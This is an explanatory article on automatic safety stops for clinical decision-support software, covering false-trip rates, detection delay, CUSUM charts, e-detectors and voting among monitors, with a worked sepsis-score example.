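# False trips and detection delay in automatic safety stops for clinical decision support

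## What an automatic stop is and how its errors are counted

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, scores or alerts. It ranges from a simple reminder to test the thyroid of a patient on a heart drug to machine-learning systems such as CHARTwatch, which gives early warning of clinical deterioration. *From compute to care* (2022), by Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, describes CHARTwatch's deployment in a Toronto hospital. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which of this software the agency considers a medical device under US law. Tools for time-critical decisions still count as devices, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. These probably include most tools that warn of sepsis.

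Clinical decision support software can go wrong after a hospital has installed it. One defence is an interlock, a mechanism that automatically blocks or stops a system when a set condition is met. Usually, a monitor computes a signal from the software's inputs or outputs, and the interlock acts when the signal crosses a threshold. The moment it acts is called the trip. Clinicians then use a fallback, which may be an older rule, a previous version of the model or their own unaided judgement.

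An imaginary hospital runs a sepsis score on its wards. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and treatment is urgent. The score combines vital signs with laboratory results, updates every hour and alerts a nurse when it passes a set value. It is designed to use blood lactate, which tends to rise in severe sepsis, in milligrams per decilitre. At 2 a.m. an upgrade to the laboratory system switches the feed to millimoles per litre. One millimole per litre is about nine milligrams per decilitre, so every lactate value is now about a ninth of what it should be. A very ill patient's lactate, which should appear as 36, appears as 4, and in milligrams per decilitre that is below the usual level in a healthy person. The system doesn't crash, but the score is now too low, and some septic patients don't trigger an alert.

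Real hospitals have had similar faults. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* (2026), a case report, describes a failed unit conversion in a clinical laboratory, where staff did not suspect the patient's result until a week later. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) warn that routine updates to a hospital's record system can change the internal definitions of variables and cause a model to make wrong predictions.

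### What the interlock stops

The narrowest interlock blocks a single output and leaves the rest of the system running. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, review five illustrative cases of unsafe AI advice and propose several fixed checks that could work this way. One would catch a daily dose of methotrexate, a drug that many patients must take weekly, and another would catch an antibiotic that interacts with the blood thinner warfarin. These checks need no statistics because the rule is known in advance and each output either breaks it or does not.

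Interlocks suit the sepsis example badly. Suppose the interlock rejects any lactate too low to be plausible. A healthy patient's value, now close to 1, fails the check, but the very ill patient's value of 4, which is the one that causes harm, may well pass. The fault becomes clear only when someone looks at many results together.

A wider interlock freezes the model at its last good version, which makes sense when an update has gone wrong. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a procedure of this type for PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging models in hospitals. A breach of the monitoring limits leads to revalidation in shadow mode, where the model runs on live data without affecting care, and then to a rollback if the problem persists. A rollback would not help in the invented hospital, because last month's model would take in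 the same mislabelled lactate and make the same mistake.

The remaining option is to switch the model off. The University of Michigan's hospital did this in April 2020 with a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic, after the pandemic had changed the patient population and the model had begun to give spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues report that the hospital's AI governing committee made the decision, so this was a human shutdown in live care, not an automatic stop. In either case, the wards lose the score and need a fallback. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, recommend that laboratories define warning and stop thresholds beforehand, with temporary suspension when safety is at risk. They present their framework as a practical proposal that nobody has formally validated.

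### What sets it off

An interlock can respond to technical faults, changed inputs or worse performance. Which of these it responds to largely determines how soon it can trip and how often it will trip falsely.

Technical faults include a dead feed, a runtime error or a field that points to the wrong test. In *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe the monitoring framework that Stanford Health Care uses, which groups these faults under "system integrity" with the side effects of changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT. Many technical faults are easy to detect, but some produce no error message. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026), a study of mortality prediction on recorded intensive-care data, reports several of these in its own pipeline. Two laboratory variables pointed to the wrong source identifiers. A mismatch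 in how the pipeline filled in missing values moved a standard measure of the model's discrimination by 0.13, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers found each defect by inspecting the pipeline's output.

An input monitor compares recent input data with data from an earlier reference period. It needs no diagnoses, so it can work within hours, but many input changes don't harm the predictions. A performance monitor compares the predictions with what happened to the patients. This is much closer to what clinicians care about, but it is slow because someone has to establish, for example, who really had sepsis. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that changes in the data and losses of performance should be tested for separately. An automatic stop needs a monitoring signal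 to trip on, but they cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

The lactate fault could set off all three, at different times. A check on the unit label would catch it with the first result after the upgrade. A check on the typical lactate value would need some hours of results. A check on missed sepsis cases might need weeks.

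### From onset to reset

Suppose the invented hospital's interlock checks once an hour whether the typical value of recent lactate results looks normal. The fault begins at 02:00 (the onset), when the feed changes units. Few patients have blood taken at night, so the first detectable sign, a dip in the recent values, does not appear until 04:00. The dip crosses the threshold at the 07:00 check and the interlock trips. New scores stop at once, but the scores from the night are still on the patient lists, where a nurse may act on them. By 07:45 staff have cleared the old scores and the wards have switched to a paper checklist, so the fallback is in force. The next afternoon, engineers switch the score back on (the reset) after correcting the conversion and testing the score on recent patients.

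Detection delay is the time from the onset of a fault to the trip, here five hours. Response time is the time from the trip until the faulty output no longer reaches patients, here 45 minutes. A lower threshold could remove at most three of the five hours of detection delay, because this signal showed no trace of the fault before 04:00. The hospital would need a different signal to remove the other two. Whether the total of five hours and 45 minutes is short enough depends on the time to harm, which is the time from onset until the fault can injure a patient.

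A fault can take far longer to detect than to repair. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, reconstructed four faults in live care at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One concerned a reminder to test thyroid function in patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, and new patients did not qualify for the reminder until they had taken it for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly. One of the investigators noticed the problem by chance during a demonstration in February 2013, more than three years after the code changed, and the hospital fixed it the next day. The investigators estimated that 9,774 reminders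 had failed to appear by then.

The opposite happened in another of the four cases. A drug classification service began reporting that no drug was an antiplatelet, so the software recommended aspirin and similar drugs for patients who already took them. Users complained almost immediately, but the hospital's teams took until the nineteenth day to find and correct the cause. A more sensitive monitor would have helped very little, but automatically blocking the alert could have spared clinicians most of an estimated 69,592 unwarranted alerts. No interlock was operating in either case, so people had to detect both faults.

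The reset also needs care, because a signal can return to normal while the fault persists. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) used 9,022 simulated faults to test detectors that might cut off a faulty power line. One detector, a logistic regression, withdrew its signal while the fault was still active in 11.1% of the episodes in which it had responded. With a detector like that, an interlock that resets itself whenever the signal clears would put the faulty output back in front of clinicians. Yousef and colleagues ask for revalidation before reactivation when a change warrants it.

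### Counting false trips

A false trip is one that occurs when no fault of the kind the interlock guards against is present. A missed fault is one that ends, or passes its deadline, without a trip. These definitions are clear enough for counting errors, although people can disagree about whether a given trip was false, particularly when the inputs have changed but the score still performs adequately.

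The interlock's errors are separate from the errors of the score it guards. University of Michigan researchers found that Epic's sepsis model alerted on nearly one in five patients, and that only 12% of those flagged went on to have sepsis during their stay, as Michigan Medicine reported in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. An interlock that compares the score's current behaviour with its past behaviour should not trip on these false alerts alone, because a score that produces many of them may be working exactly as it did when it was approved.

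Accuracy per reading, the share of readings on which an interlock is right, is close to useless as a measure when faults are rare. Suppose the hospital's interlock checks once an hour, which gives 8,760 readings a year, and there are two real faults a year of ten hours each. An interlock that never trips is right on 8,740 of the readings, or 99.8%. It scores higher than one that flags every faulty hour and raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy ones, which is right on 99.0%.

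The same problem is less obvious in the power-line simulations. Oelhaf and colleagues compared three machine-learning detectors on the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector scores a random faulty reading above a random healthy one. All three scored above 0.999. But when the researchers set the detectors to nearly the same rate of false trips, the share of readings missed during established faults ranged from 0.007% to 1.99%, a roughly 280-fold difference.

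Counting false trips per unit of time is more informative, because staff cannot interpret a rate per reading until they know how often the readings come. A 1% false-positive rate gives about 88 false trips a year with hourly checks and more than 5,000 with a check every minute. If the hourly interlock also catches both of the year's real faults, it trips about 90 times and only about 2% of those trips are real. A nurse or engineer who assumes that the latest trip is false will be right 44 times out of 45. To reduce false trips to one a year with hourly checks, the hospital would need a false-positive rate near 0.01% per check.

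This calculation assumes that the checks are independent and that the system resets immediately after each false trip, neither of which is quite realistic. An interlock that checks the last day of results every hour uses nearly the same data each time, so its false positives come in runs, and the count is lower if staff treat each run as a single trip. A slow reset also lowers the count. If each false trip keeps the score offline for 12 hours, the yearly number falls from 88 to about 78, but only because the interlock cannot trip while the score is off, and the hospital goes without the score for about 39 days a year. Reports should therefore give the hours spent on the fallback as well as the number of trips.

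In a study by Oelhaf and colleagues, counting errors by reading and by episode gave very different rates, even though the readings overlapped heavily. After a simulated fault had cleared, their detectors gave a false signal on only 0.12 to 0.16% of readings. But each episode contained several hundred readings, and between 11.3% and 19.1% of episodes had at least one false signal in that period. False signals were far rarer before the fault, so they clustered after it, probably because the disturbance left traces in the measurements for a while. A hospital monitor that averages over the past day could also give more false signals just after a repair, while its average still includes the bad values.

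False trips are also hard to count when an interlock blocks single outputs, because a wrongly blocked output never reaches a clinician who might object. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses automated judges, systems that accept or reject another system's clinical outputs as they appear, and recommends that clinicians review samples of both accepted and rejected outputs. Without a review of rejected outputs, a hospital will record almost no false blocks, even if many occur.

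### Counting faults, and the delay in catching them

Faults need a different unit, the episode, which counts each fault once from onset to end. In a year with one ten-day fault and ten one-hour faults, an interlock could flag every hour of the long fault and none of the short ones. It would catch 240 of the 250 faulty hourly readings, or 96%, but miss ten of the eleven faults.

A mean detection delay covers only the faults that led to a trip, so it can make a poor interlock look fast. Suppose five abrupt and five gradual faults occur. Interlock A trips on the abrupt ones after one hour and on the gradual ones after eleven, for a mean of six hours. Interlock B trips on the abrupt ones after two hours and never on the gradual ones, for a mean of two hours. B's mean is a third of A's, even though B was slower on every abrupt fault and missed every gradual one. To make the figures comparable,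 an evaluator can report the share of missed faults next to the mean delay, or set a deadline and count it as the delay for each missed fault. With a deadline of 24 hours, B's mean rises to 13 hours and A's stays at six.

The power-line study has an example of this, again in simulation. A conventional detector based on imbalance between the line's currents had a median delay of about 10 milliseconds, well within the 40-millisecond deadline, but by that deadline it had still not responded to 25.5% of the faults. Some faults leave the three currents balanced, so they produce no lasting imbalance for this detector to respond to. For this reason, Oelhaf and colleagues report the failure rate alongside the delay and count every fault without a signal as a failure to trip.

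A threshold that produces fewer false trips also takes longer to detect real problems, and people disagree about where to set it. Some would fix a tolerable rate of false trips, then choose the monitor with the shortest delay at that rate. One example is a CUSUM chart, which adds up small departures from normal and trips when the total gets too large. Others would start with how long a problem takes to cause harm and require a trip within that time, even if this means more false trips. Decision analysts would assign a loss to each false trip and each hour of delay, and choose the threshold with the lowest expected total loss. Those who consider a full stop too drastic for most signals would have the software warn clinicians or switch to a more limited mode, and shut down only in the worst cases.

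## Fixing the rate of false trips, then shortening the delay

Statisticians who design monitors usually fix the rate of false trips first, then look for the shortest delay. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) recommends the same order for hospital AI. It proposes control charts, which plot a summary of a system's behaviour over time and raise an alarm when the summary leaves its normal range.

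Fixing the rate of false trips first has practical advantages. A hospital has months of readings from a healthy system, so it can estimate how often a monitor would trip falsely. It has few recorded faults, perhaps none, and the next fault may not resemble them. Ward managers can probably agree on how many false stops a year they could cope with, but putting a figure on the harm from each false trip and each day of delay is much harder. A fixed rate also makes comparisons between monitors fair, because any monitor can look fast if it trips often enough.

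*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) makes such a comparison for text from language models, not clinical software. The researchers set every detector to give a false alarm about once in 100 tokens (words or parts of words), then compared how long each took to detect that a model had started to make things up. Among the cases that the detectors caught, most of the improvement came from a more flexible way of scoring each token, which cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding up the scores over time cut it by another 4.5.

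### From single readings to a running total

Walter Shewhart devised control charts for American factories in the 1920s. Their usual limits are three standard deviations above and below the average for a healthy process. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a healthy process crosses these limits about once in 370 readings. This figure is the average run length, the mean number of readings before a monitor trips. It should be long when there is no fault and short after one begins.

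A Shewhart chart tests each reading separately. It would detect the lactate fault in the invented hospital at once, because a ninefold drop in the typical value would cross any sensible limit. It is slow to detect small, lasting changes, because after a shift of one standard deviation only about one reading in 44 crosses the limit.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the readings up, which became the CUSUM chart. Suppose the hospital tracks the share of ward patients that its sepsis score flags each day. The share is normally 8%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A new laboratory analyser then reads lactate slightly too low, and the average falls to 6.5%. The monitor first turns each day's share into a standardised reading z, the number of standard deviations by which it falls short of 8%. These readings average 0 before the fault and 1 after it. The monitor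 then updates a running sum S once a day:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The interlock trips when S(t) exceeds the threshold h. Each day the monitor subtracts a small allowance, k, so that ordinary variation does not build up. Designers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, which gives k = 0.5 here. The sum never falls below zero, so a long healthy period cannot produce a negative total that would hide a later fault.

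Suppose the last two readings before the fault are 0.3 and −0.8. Both are below 0.5, so the sum stays at zero. The first seven readings with the new analyser are 1.4, 0.2, 1.9, 0.8, 1.6, 0.4 and 1.7. The sum becomes 0.9, 0.6, 2.0, 2.3, 3.4, 3.3 and 4.5, so with h = 4 the interlock trips on the seventh day. The highest reading was 1.9, well below Shewhart's limit of 3.

CUSUM and Shewhart charts can be compared fairly only at the same rate of false trips. According to SigmaXL, a vendor of statistical software, a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a threshold of about 4.77 averages 370 readings between false trips, the same as a Shewhart chart. At that setting, the CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings on average, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart. For a shift of three standard deviations, both take two or three readings.

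CUSUM charts have also been used in medicine to monitor things other than software. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a chart run retrospectively on a year of routine birth records. The chart signalled a rise in newborns with low scores on the Apgar, a quick rating of a baby's condition. There were 27 such babies, ten more than expected. The researchers warn that a signal shows only that the rate has changed, and that any investigation should start by checking the data. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* suggests a newer use, charting how often clinicians disagree with an automated judge on audited cases.

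### What fewer false trips cost in delay

David Siegmund's approximation gives both average run lengths of a CUSUM without simulation. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, write it out for k = 0.5. With b = h + 1.166, the formulas for one reading a day are:

Mean days to a false trip = 2(e^b − 1 − b)

Mean delay for a fault of one standard deviation = 2(e^(−b) − 1 + b)

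The 1.166 corrects for the sum usually jumping past the threshold instead of landing on it. At h = 4, b is 5.166 and e^b is about 175.2. The first formula gives 2 × (175.2 − 6.166), or about 338 days. The second gives 2 × (0.006 + 4.166), or about 8.3 days.

| Threshold h | Mean days to a false trip | False trips a year | Mean delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
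| 5 | 938 | 0.4 | 10.3 |

These are theoretical values for independent, normally distributed readings and a monitor that detects changes in only one direction. The approximation is good under those conditions. It predicts a delay of 7.34 readings for a chart with a false trip every 200 readings, and Chen and colleagues obtained 7.31 in a simulation.

Each step down the table makes false trips almost three times rarer and adds only two days to the delay. In a healthy system the sum tends to fall by half a unit a day, so it can reach the threshold only through a run of unlucky readings. Raising the threshold by one unit makes such a run about 2.7 times rarer. After the fault, the sum tends to rise by half a unit a day, so it takes two more days to climb each extra unit. The delay therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the time between false trips. If A is that time in days, the delay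 is close to 2 ln(A/2) − 2 days. Doubling A adds about 1.4 days, and a tenfold increase adds about 4.6.

The best argument for fixing the false-trip rate first is that a hospital can go from one false trip a year to one every ten years and wait less than five extra days for a trip when a real fault of this size occurs.

Smaller faults take much longer to detect at any rate of false trips. A CUSUM designed to detect a fault of half a standard deviation, and set to one false trip every 338 days, takes a mean of about 23 days to detect it. The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the fault's size, so a better signal or more patients per reading can save more time than a lower threshold.

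The time to a false trip also varies widely around its mean. False trips come at a nearly constant rate, so about two-thirds of monitors with a mean of 338 days would trip falsely within their first year, and a few within the first month.

### Worst-case and average delay

The delays in the table assume that the sum is zero when the fault begins. If h = 4 and the sum is already 2, the trip comes about three days sooner. The delay therefore depends on readings from before the fault. There are two standard ways to deal with this, named after the statisticians Gary Lorden and Moshe Pollak. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes both.

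For each possible day of onset, Lorden's criterion takes the mean delay after the least favourable history, meaning the earlier readings that would make the monitor slowest. It then takes the largest of these means over all onset days. For a CUSUM, the least favourable history is one that leaves the sum at zero, so the table's delays are worst-case delays by Lorden's criterion. Pollak's criterion averages the delay over all histories in which the monitor has not yet tripped, then takes the worst onset day, and is never larger than Lorden's. Both criteria use means over the readings that follow the fault, so neither limits how long an individual fault can go undetected.

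Under Lorden's criterion, if the distributions of healthy and faulty readings are both known, no monitor with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM. Under Pollak's criterion, the same holds in the limit as false trips become very rare. So once a hospital has chosen its rate of false trips, it knows which monitor achieves the shortest possible delay for a given signal.

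The result depends on knowing what the fault will look like. In *CGR-CUSUM*, Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022) study failures of hip replacements in the Dutch national register, and warn that a wrong guess about the expected rise in failures can lead to false signals and long delays. They propose a chart that estimates the rise from the data. The estimate takes time to settle, so a chart with a correct guess can still detect the rise sooner.

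### CUSUM charts on medical images

Researchers at the FDA have done much of the work on CUSUM charts for medical AI. In an early example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues monitored inputs by measuring how far each incoming image lay from the images a model was built for, such as chest X-rays. In a simulation with 100 X-rays a day, the share of images that did not belong rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, and the monitor detected the change within two days with few false positives. Limits at three standard deviations worked well for detecting single images, and the CUSUM was better at finding small, persistent changes in the stream.

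A more recent study, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), monitored the model's output instead of its inputs. The researchers, from the FDA and academic partners, ran a CUSUM on the results of a breast cancer detection model, using recorded mammograms from a public dataset. They tracked the share of mammograms that the model called negative, which can be measured without diagnoses. For an abrupt drift of 1.5 standard deviations, the mean delay was 5 days and the mean time between false alarms was 293 days. The delay is consistent with Siegmund's formula, which gives about 4.7 days for a drift of that size with h = 4 and k = 0.5. The chart raised an alarm but did not stop anything, and it was not tested in live care.

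The number of cases a day matters because the drift is measured in standard deviations, and a daily share based on few patients varies a lot by chance. If a model calls 85% of mammograms negative and reads 40 a day, the standard deviation of the daily share is about 5.6 percentage points, so a drift of 1.5 standard deviations is a change of about 8.5 points. With 400 mammograms a day, the same drift would be about 2.7 points. Prathapan and colleagues consider the variation at 40 cases a day reasonable. At that volume, they expect settings that still give a short delay to produce almost no false alarms in 60 days. A small clinic could get the same figures in standard deviations and still miss a much larger loss of performance.

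In an earlier paper by the same group, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (2024), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues passed recorded mammograms through a filter that removes image noise. The filter raised the model's specificity, the share of cancer-free cases it correctly calls negative, from 0.837 to 0.876. Raising the alarm threshold from 4 to 5 increased the mean time between false alarms from 285 to 990 days and the mean detection delay only from 3.1 to 4.1 days, as expected if the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. But each of the 1,000 runs contained only 60 healthy days, and the researchers estimated the time between false alarms by dividing the total number of healthy days by the number of false alarms. The estimate of 14,979 days for one of the stricter settings is therefore based on about four false alarms.

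The FDA group at DIDSR, one of the agency's research divisions, has also released *AIM-CU*, a tool for hospitals and developers. The user enters an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the software computes CUSUM settings that meet it, then estimates the detection delay for a drift of a given size. According to its disclaimer, using the tool implies no FDA endorsement and brings no advantage in regulatory decisions.

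AIM-CU follows the statistical view exactly and has the same limitation. The user must supply the acceptable rate of false alarms, and the calculation does not show whether the resulting delay is short enough to be safe for patients. *KAISEN* (2026), which tested CUSUM thresholds on clinical risk models with injected shifts, makes the similar point that a setting with no false alarms is not necessarily the best, because a degraded model may keep scoring patients until the monitor detects the shift.

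### When the false-trip rate is not what it seems

The accuracy of the average run length depends on the assumptions behind it, and false trips are more sensitive to these assumptions than delays are. A false trip comes from an unusual run of healthy readings, so it depends on the extremes of their distribution, while the delay depends mostly on the average reading after the fault.

In simulations published in 2024, Prathapan and colleagues ran the CUSUM first on normally distributed readings and then on a classifier's daily area under the ROC curve, with the same mean, drift and standard deviation. The detection delays differed by less than 15%. But with h = 4 and k = 1, the time between false alarms fell from 8,197 days to 1,038. With the more sensitive setting of h = 4 and k = 0.6, the times were close, at 404 and 468 days. This agrees with the 2026 study, which found that a CUSUM tuned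 to small shifts can be robust to non-normal data. A hospital therefore has the least reason to trust the theoretical rate when it picks a strict setting to make false trips very rare.

The table assumes that each day's reading is independent of the last, but patients stay on a ward for several days and infections come in waves. Suppose 30% of each day's departure from normal carries over to the next. Bad days then tend to follow bad days, and the sum climbs further by chance. If we roughly approximate the correlation as extra variance, the mean time to a false trip at h = 4 drops from 338 days to about two months. If the hospital knows about the correlation, it can raise the threshold to compensate or remove the predictable part of the signal first.

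The monitor needs the mean and standard deviation of healthy readings, so a clinic must first run the model for a period in which nothing is wrong. Prathapan and colleagues name this as a limitation. With 30 days of baseline data, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.18 standard deviations. At h = 4, an error of that size in one direction cuts the mean time to a false trip from 338 days to about 110. An error in the other direction raises the mean time to more than 1,200 days and makes the monitor slower to detect a fault. Even with 100 days of data, typical errors give a mean time between about 180 and 670 days.

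A baseline can be too long, because old data may no longer describe the present. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, a public health surveillance study, compared baselines of 7, 14, 28 and 56 days at similar false alarm rates. The median timeliness of detection (lower is earlier) was 13 with the 7-day baseline, 6 with 28 days and 12 with 56 days. A baseline built from patient outcomes has another problem, because clinicians who act on a correct alert may prevent the outcome it predicted.

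The worked table assumes that the fault arrives all at once. If the average reading instead drifts up by 0.02 standard deviations a day, it takes 25 days to reach the allowance of 0.5. Until then the sum still tends to fall, although less than before, and any trip is largely due to chance. The thyroid reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital failed gradually like this. A smaller k helps, but it needs a higher threshold to keep false trips at the same rate, and this delays the response to abrupt faults. R Documentation's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* describes a function that designers can use to calculate the effect of drift beforehand for a one-sided chart.

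A hospital could also run two charts, one for abrupt faults and one for slow drift. That adds to the number of monitors.

### Many monitors at once

Even a single chart usually contains two monitors, one for increases and one for decreases. According to SAS's documentation page *CUSUMARL Function*, their false-trip rates add. With h = 4, a two-sided chart therefore trips falsely about every 169 days, compared with 338 for a one-sided chart.

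Hospitals will need many more than two monitors, since they may want a separate one for each model, each ward and each important input. A time between false trips of 293 days, as in the 2026 mammography study, may be acceptable for one monitor, but 50 such monitors would average about 62 false trips a year (50 × 365 / 293), or more than one a week. If the monitors were correlated, the false trips would cluster, but their average number would stay the same as long as each monitor's false-trip rate did not change.

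Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran into this problem with recorded chest X-rays. Their study covered two commercial AI products at two NHS trusts, although the results here come from only one of them. They ran a separate CUSUM chart for each product, finding and direction of change, adjusted for patients' age and sex. They set the thresholds using 5,000 simulated runs per finding, so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Four charts signalled a drift, including one for an unfolded aorta and one for a mass in the middle of the chest. At that rate, one false alarm is expected for every 20 charts, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the signals may be due to chance because they didn't correct for the number of charts.

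Delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the time between false trips, so false trips can be made much rarer without a proportionate increase in delay. To have one false trip a year across all 50 monitors, each monitor must trip falsely only once in 50 years. For the normal readings in the worked table, this requires raising h from about 3.9 to about 8.0. The mean delay for a fault of one standard deviation then doubles from 8 to 16 days, while false trips fall from 62 a year to one. That may be a very good trade-off for a slow-acting fault. However, no hospital could check such a low false-trip rate by observation, and simulations by Prathapan and colleagues show that the theory can be least accurate at strict settings.

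### Guarantees with fewer assumptions

Shin and colleagues developed e-detectors to control false alarms without a precise model of healthy data. E-detectors are easiest to understand as bets. Suppose the hospital bets one new pound every day that the system has become faulty, and leaves its earlier bets running. The odds are set so that no bet makes a profit on average while the system is healthy. After t healthy days the hospital has staked t pounds, so its bets are worth at most t pounds on average.

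If the interlock trips when the bets are worth 1,000 pounds, the mean time to a trip in a healthy system must be at least 1,000 days, because otherwise the hospital would on average hold more than it had staked. Essentially the same argument shows that a threshold of 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. The guarantee holds for any number of readings, and they need not be normal, independent or identically distributed.

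The hospital must still define what counts as healthy, for example that the readings lie between two fixed limits and their mean does not exceed a certain value. The researchers demonstrate the method on recorded basketball scores, assuming only that the margin in a game is never more than 80 points. The detector finds an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

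Avoiding assumptions lengthens the detection delay. In the worked example, with normal readings and a fault of one standard deviation, the CUSUM form of the e-detector is the same running sum as before, except that its guaranteed threshold is h = ln(1/α). To guarantee 338 days between false trips, the hospital needs h = 5.8 instead of 4, which raises the mean delay from 8.3 to about 12 days. If the readings are normal and independent, the actual time between false trips is then about 2,150 days, more than six times the guaranteed time. The extra delay is about 3.6 days in every row of the table.

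Shin and colleagues say this threshold may be very conservative for the CUSUM form. When a tighter threshold is not available, they recommend a form based on the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. This form adds up all the bets instead of counting only the most successful one, as the CUSUM form does. At the same threshold, it therefore always trips at least as early as the CUSUM form and keeps the same guarantee.

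Not knowing the size of the fault adds further delay. The detector can divide its weight among several component detectors, each suited to a different size, but only some of them will then build up evidence of the actual fault. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, notes that the number of component detectors needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between healthy and faulty behaviour. Shin and colleagues prove that for some types of data, such as readings whose extremes are no more common than in a normal distribution, the delay still grows at close to the best possible rate as false alarms become rarer.

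The guarantee does not require independent readings, but it does require that the bets have no expected profit on any healthy day, given everything that happened before. On a ward where one bad day makes another more likely, a limit on the long-run mean is not enough, because the expected reading after a bad day may exceed it. The hospital has to model these ordinary bad spells or set the limit high enough to cover them, and a higher limit makes small faults harder to detect. A wrong baseline also voids the guarantee.

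Some hospitals might prefer a stronger guarantee, such as at most a 5% chance of any false trip, however long the monitor runs. E-detectors can provide this if the stakes shrink over time so that their total never exceeds one pound. But this leaves less money for later bets, so the delay in detecting the same fault grows without limit as the monitor ages.

E-detectors are more helpful with many monitors, because the average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector. A hospital could average the evidence from its 50 monitors and apply a single threshold of 365, which would guarantee a mean of at least a year between false trips for the whole set. The guarantee holds however the monitors are correlated, provided that each bet is fair given the past readings of all 50. If only one monitor responds to a fault, its evidence must grow 50 times larger than it would need to if that monitor were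 used alone. For a fault of one standard deviation, this takes about eight more days, almost exactly the delay added by raising all 50 CUSUM thresholds.

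## Tripping before harm can occur, at the price of more false trips

A CUSUM that trips falsely about once a year takes eight days on average to detect a fault of one standard deviation. If that fault can injure a patient on the third day, the monitor is too slow, however rarely it trips falsely. Safety engineers therefore require detection delay plus response time to be shorter than the time to harm, and accept whatever rate of false trips results.

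Two international standards guide engineers who design safety interlocks. IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronic systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process industries such as chemicals and oil. Process engineers call the time to harm the "process safety time". It runs from a failure in the plant or its controls to the hazardous event that would follow if no interlock acted. An interlock has a "dangerous undetected failure" when it can no longer act and nobody knows. A false trip, which engineers call a "spurious trip", shuts down a healthy plant. IEC 61508 classes an interlock failure that causes one as "safe". That word fits a hospital less well, because switching off a working sepsis score can also hurt patients.

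Under IEC 61511, designers state the highest rate of spurious trips they can accept. But an interlock's safety level depends on how often it would fail to act when it is needed. At the lowest of the four levels, it may fail on 1% to 10% of those occasions.

A plant can restart after a spurious trip, but it cannot undo an explosion. Starting from the time to harm also works for a hospital that has never recorded a fault, because clinicians know roughly how fast a septic patient gets worse and can estimate the time to harm without knowing what the next software fault will look like.

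In the invented hospital, suppose clinicians judge that the lactate fault could injure a patient four hours after it begins at 02:00. The response takes 45 minutes, so the interlock must trip by 05:15, but it tripped at 07:00. The first sign appeared at 04:00, so only the checks at 04:00 and 05:00 could have met the deadline. To trip at either check, the interlock would have needed a threshold low enough to react to a small dip in a few night-time results, which would also make it trip on many healthy nights. A check on the unit label would meet the deadline without these false trips.

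Some faults show up only as a small shift, and no such check exists for them. Shortening the delay for these faults causes many more false trips. Siegmund's formulas show that, for a shift of one standard deviation, cutting the mean delay from eight days to five raises the number of false trips from about one a year to between six and seven, and cutting it to three days raises the number to about 24. These delays are theoretical means, so many individual faults would still take longer than three days to detect. If a hospital cannot tolerate 24 false trips a year, a safety engineer would keep the deadline, and the hospital would have to find a better signal, respond faster, add monitors or stop using the software for that purpose.

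### Several monitors and a vote

Using several monitors for the same job can reduce both false trips and missed faults. Suppose a monitor checks once a day, trips falsely on 2% of healthy days and misses 5% of faults. If the hospital adds one or two more monitors with the same error rates and independent errors, it has to decide how many must agree before the interlock trips.

If two independent monitors each miss 5% of faults and have a 2% false-trip rate, an interlock that either can trip misses 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of faults. But its false-trip rate is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%, because either monitor can cause a false trip. Requiring both to agree results in fewer false trips but more missed faults. With three independent monitors and a majority vote, an error needs at least two monitors to be wrong together, which has probability 3p² − 2p³ if each has error rate p.

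| Monitors that must agree | False trips, share of healthy days | False trips a year | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 2% | 7.3 | 5% |
| One of two | 3.96% | 14.5 | 0.25% |
| Two of two | 0.04% | 0.15 | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.43 | 0.73% |

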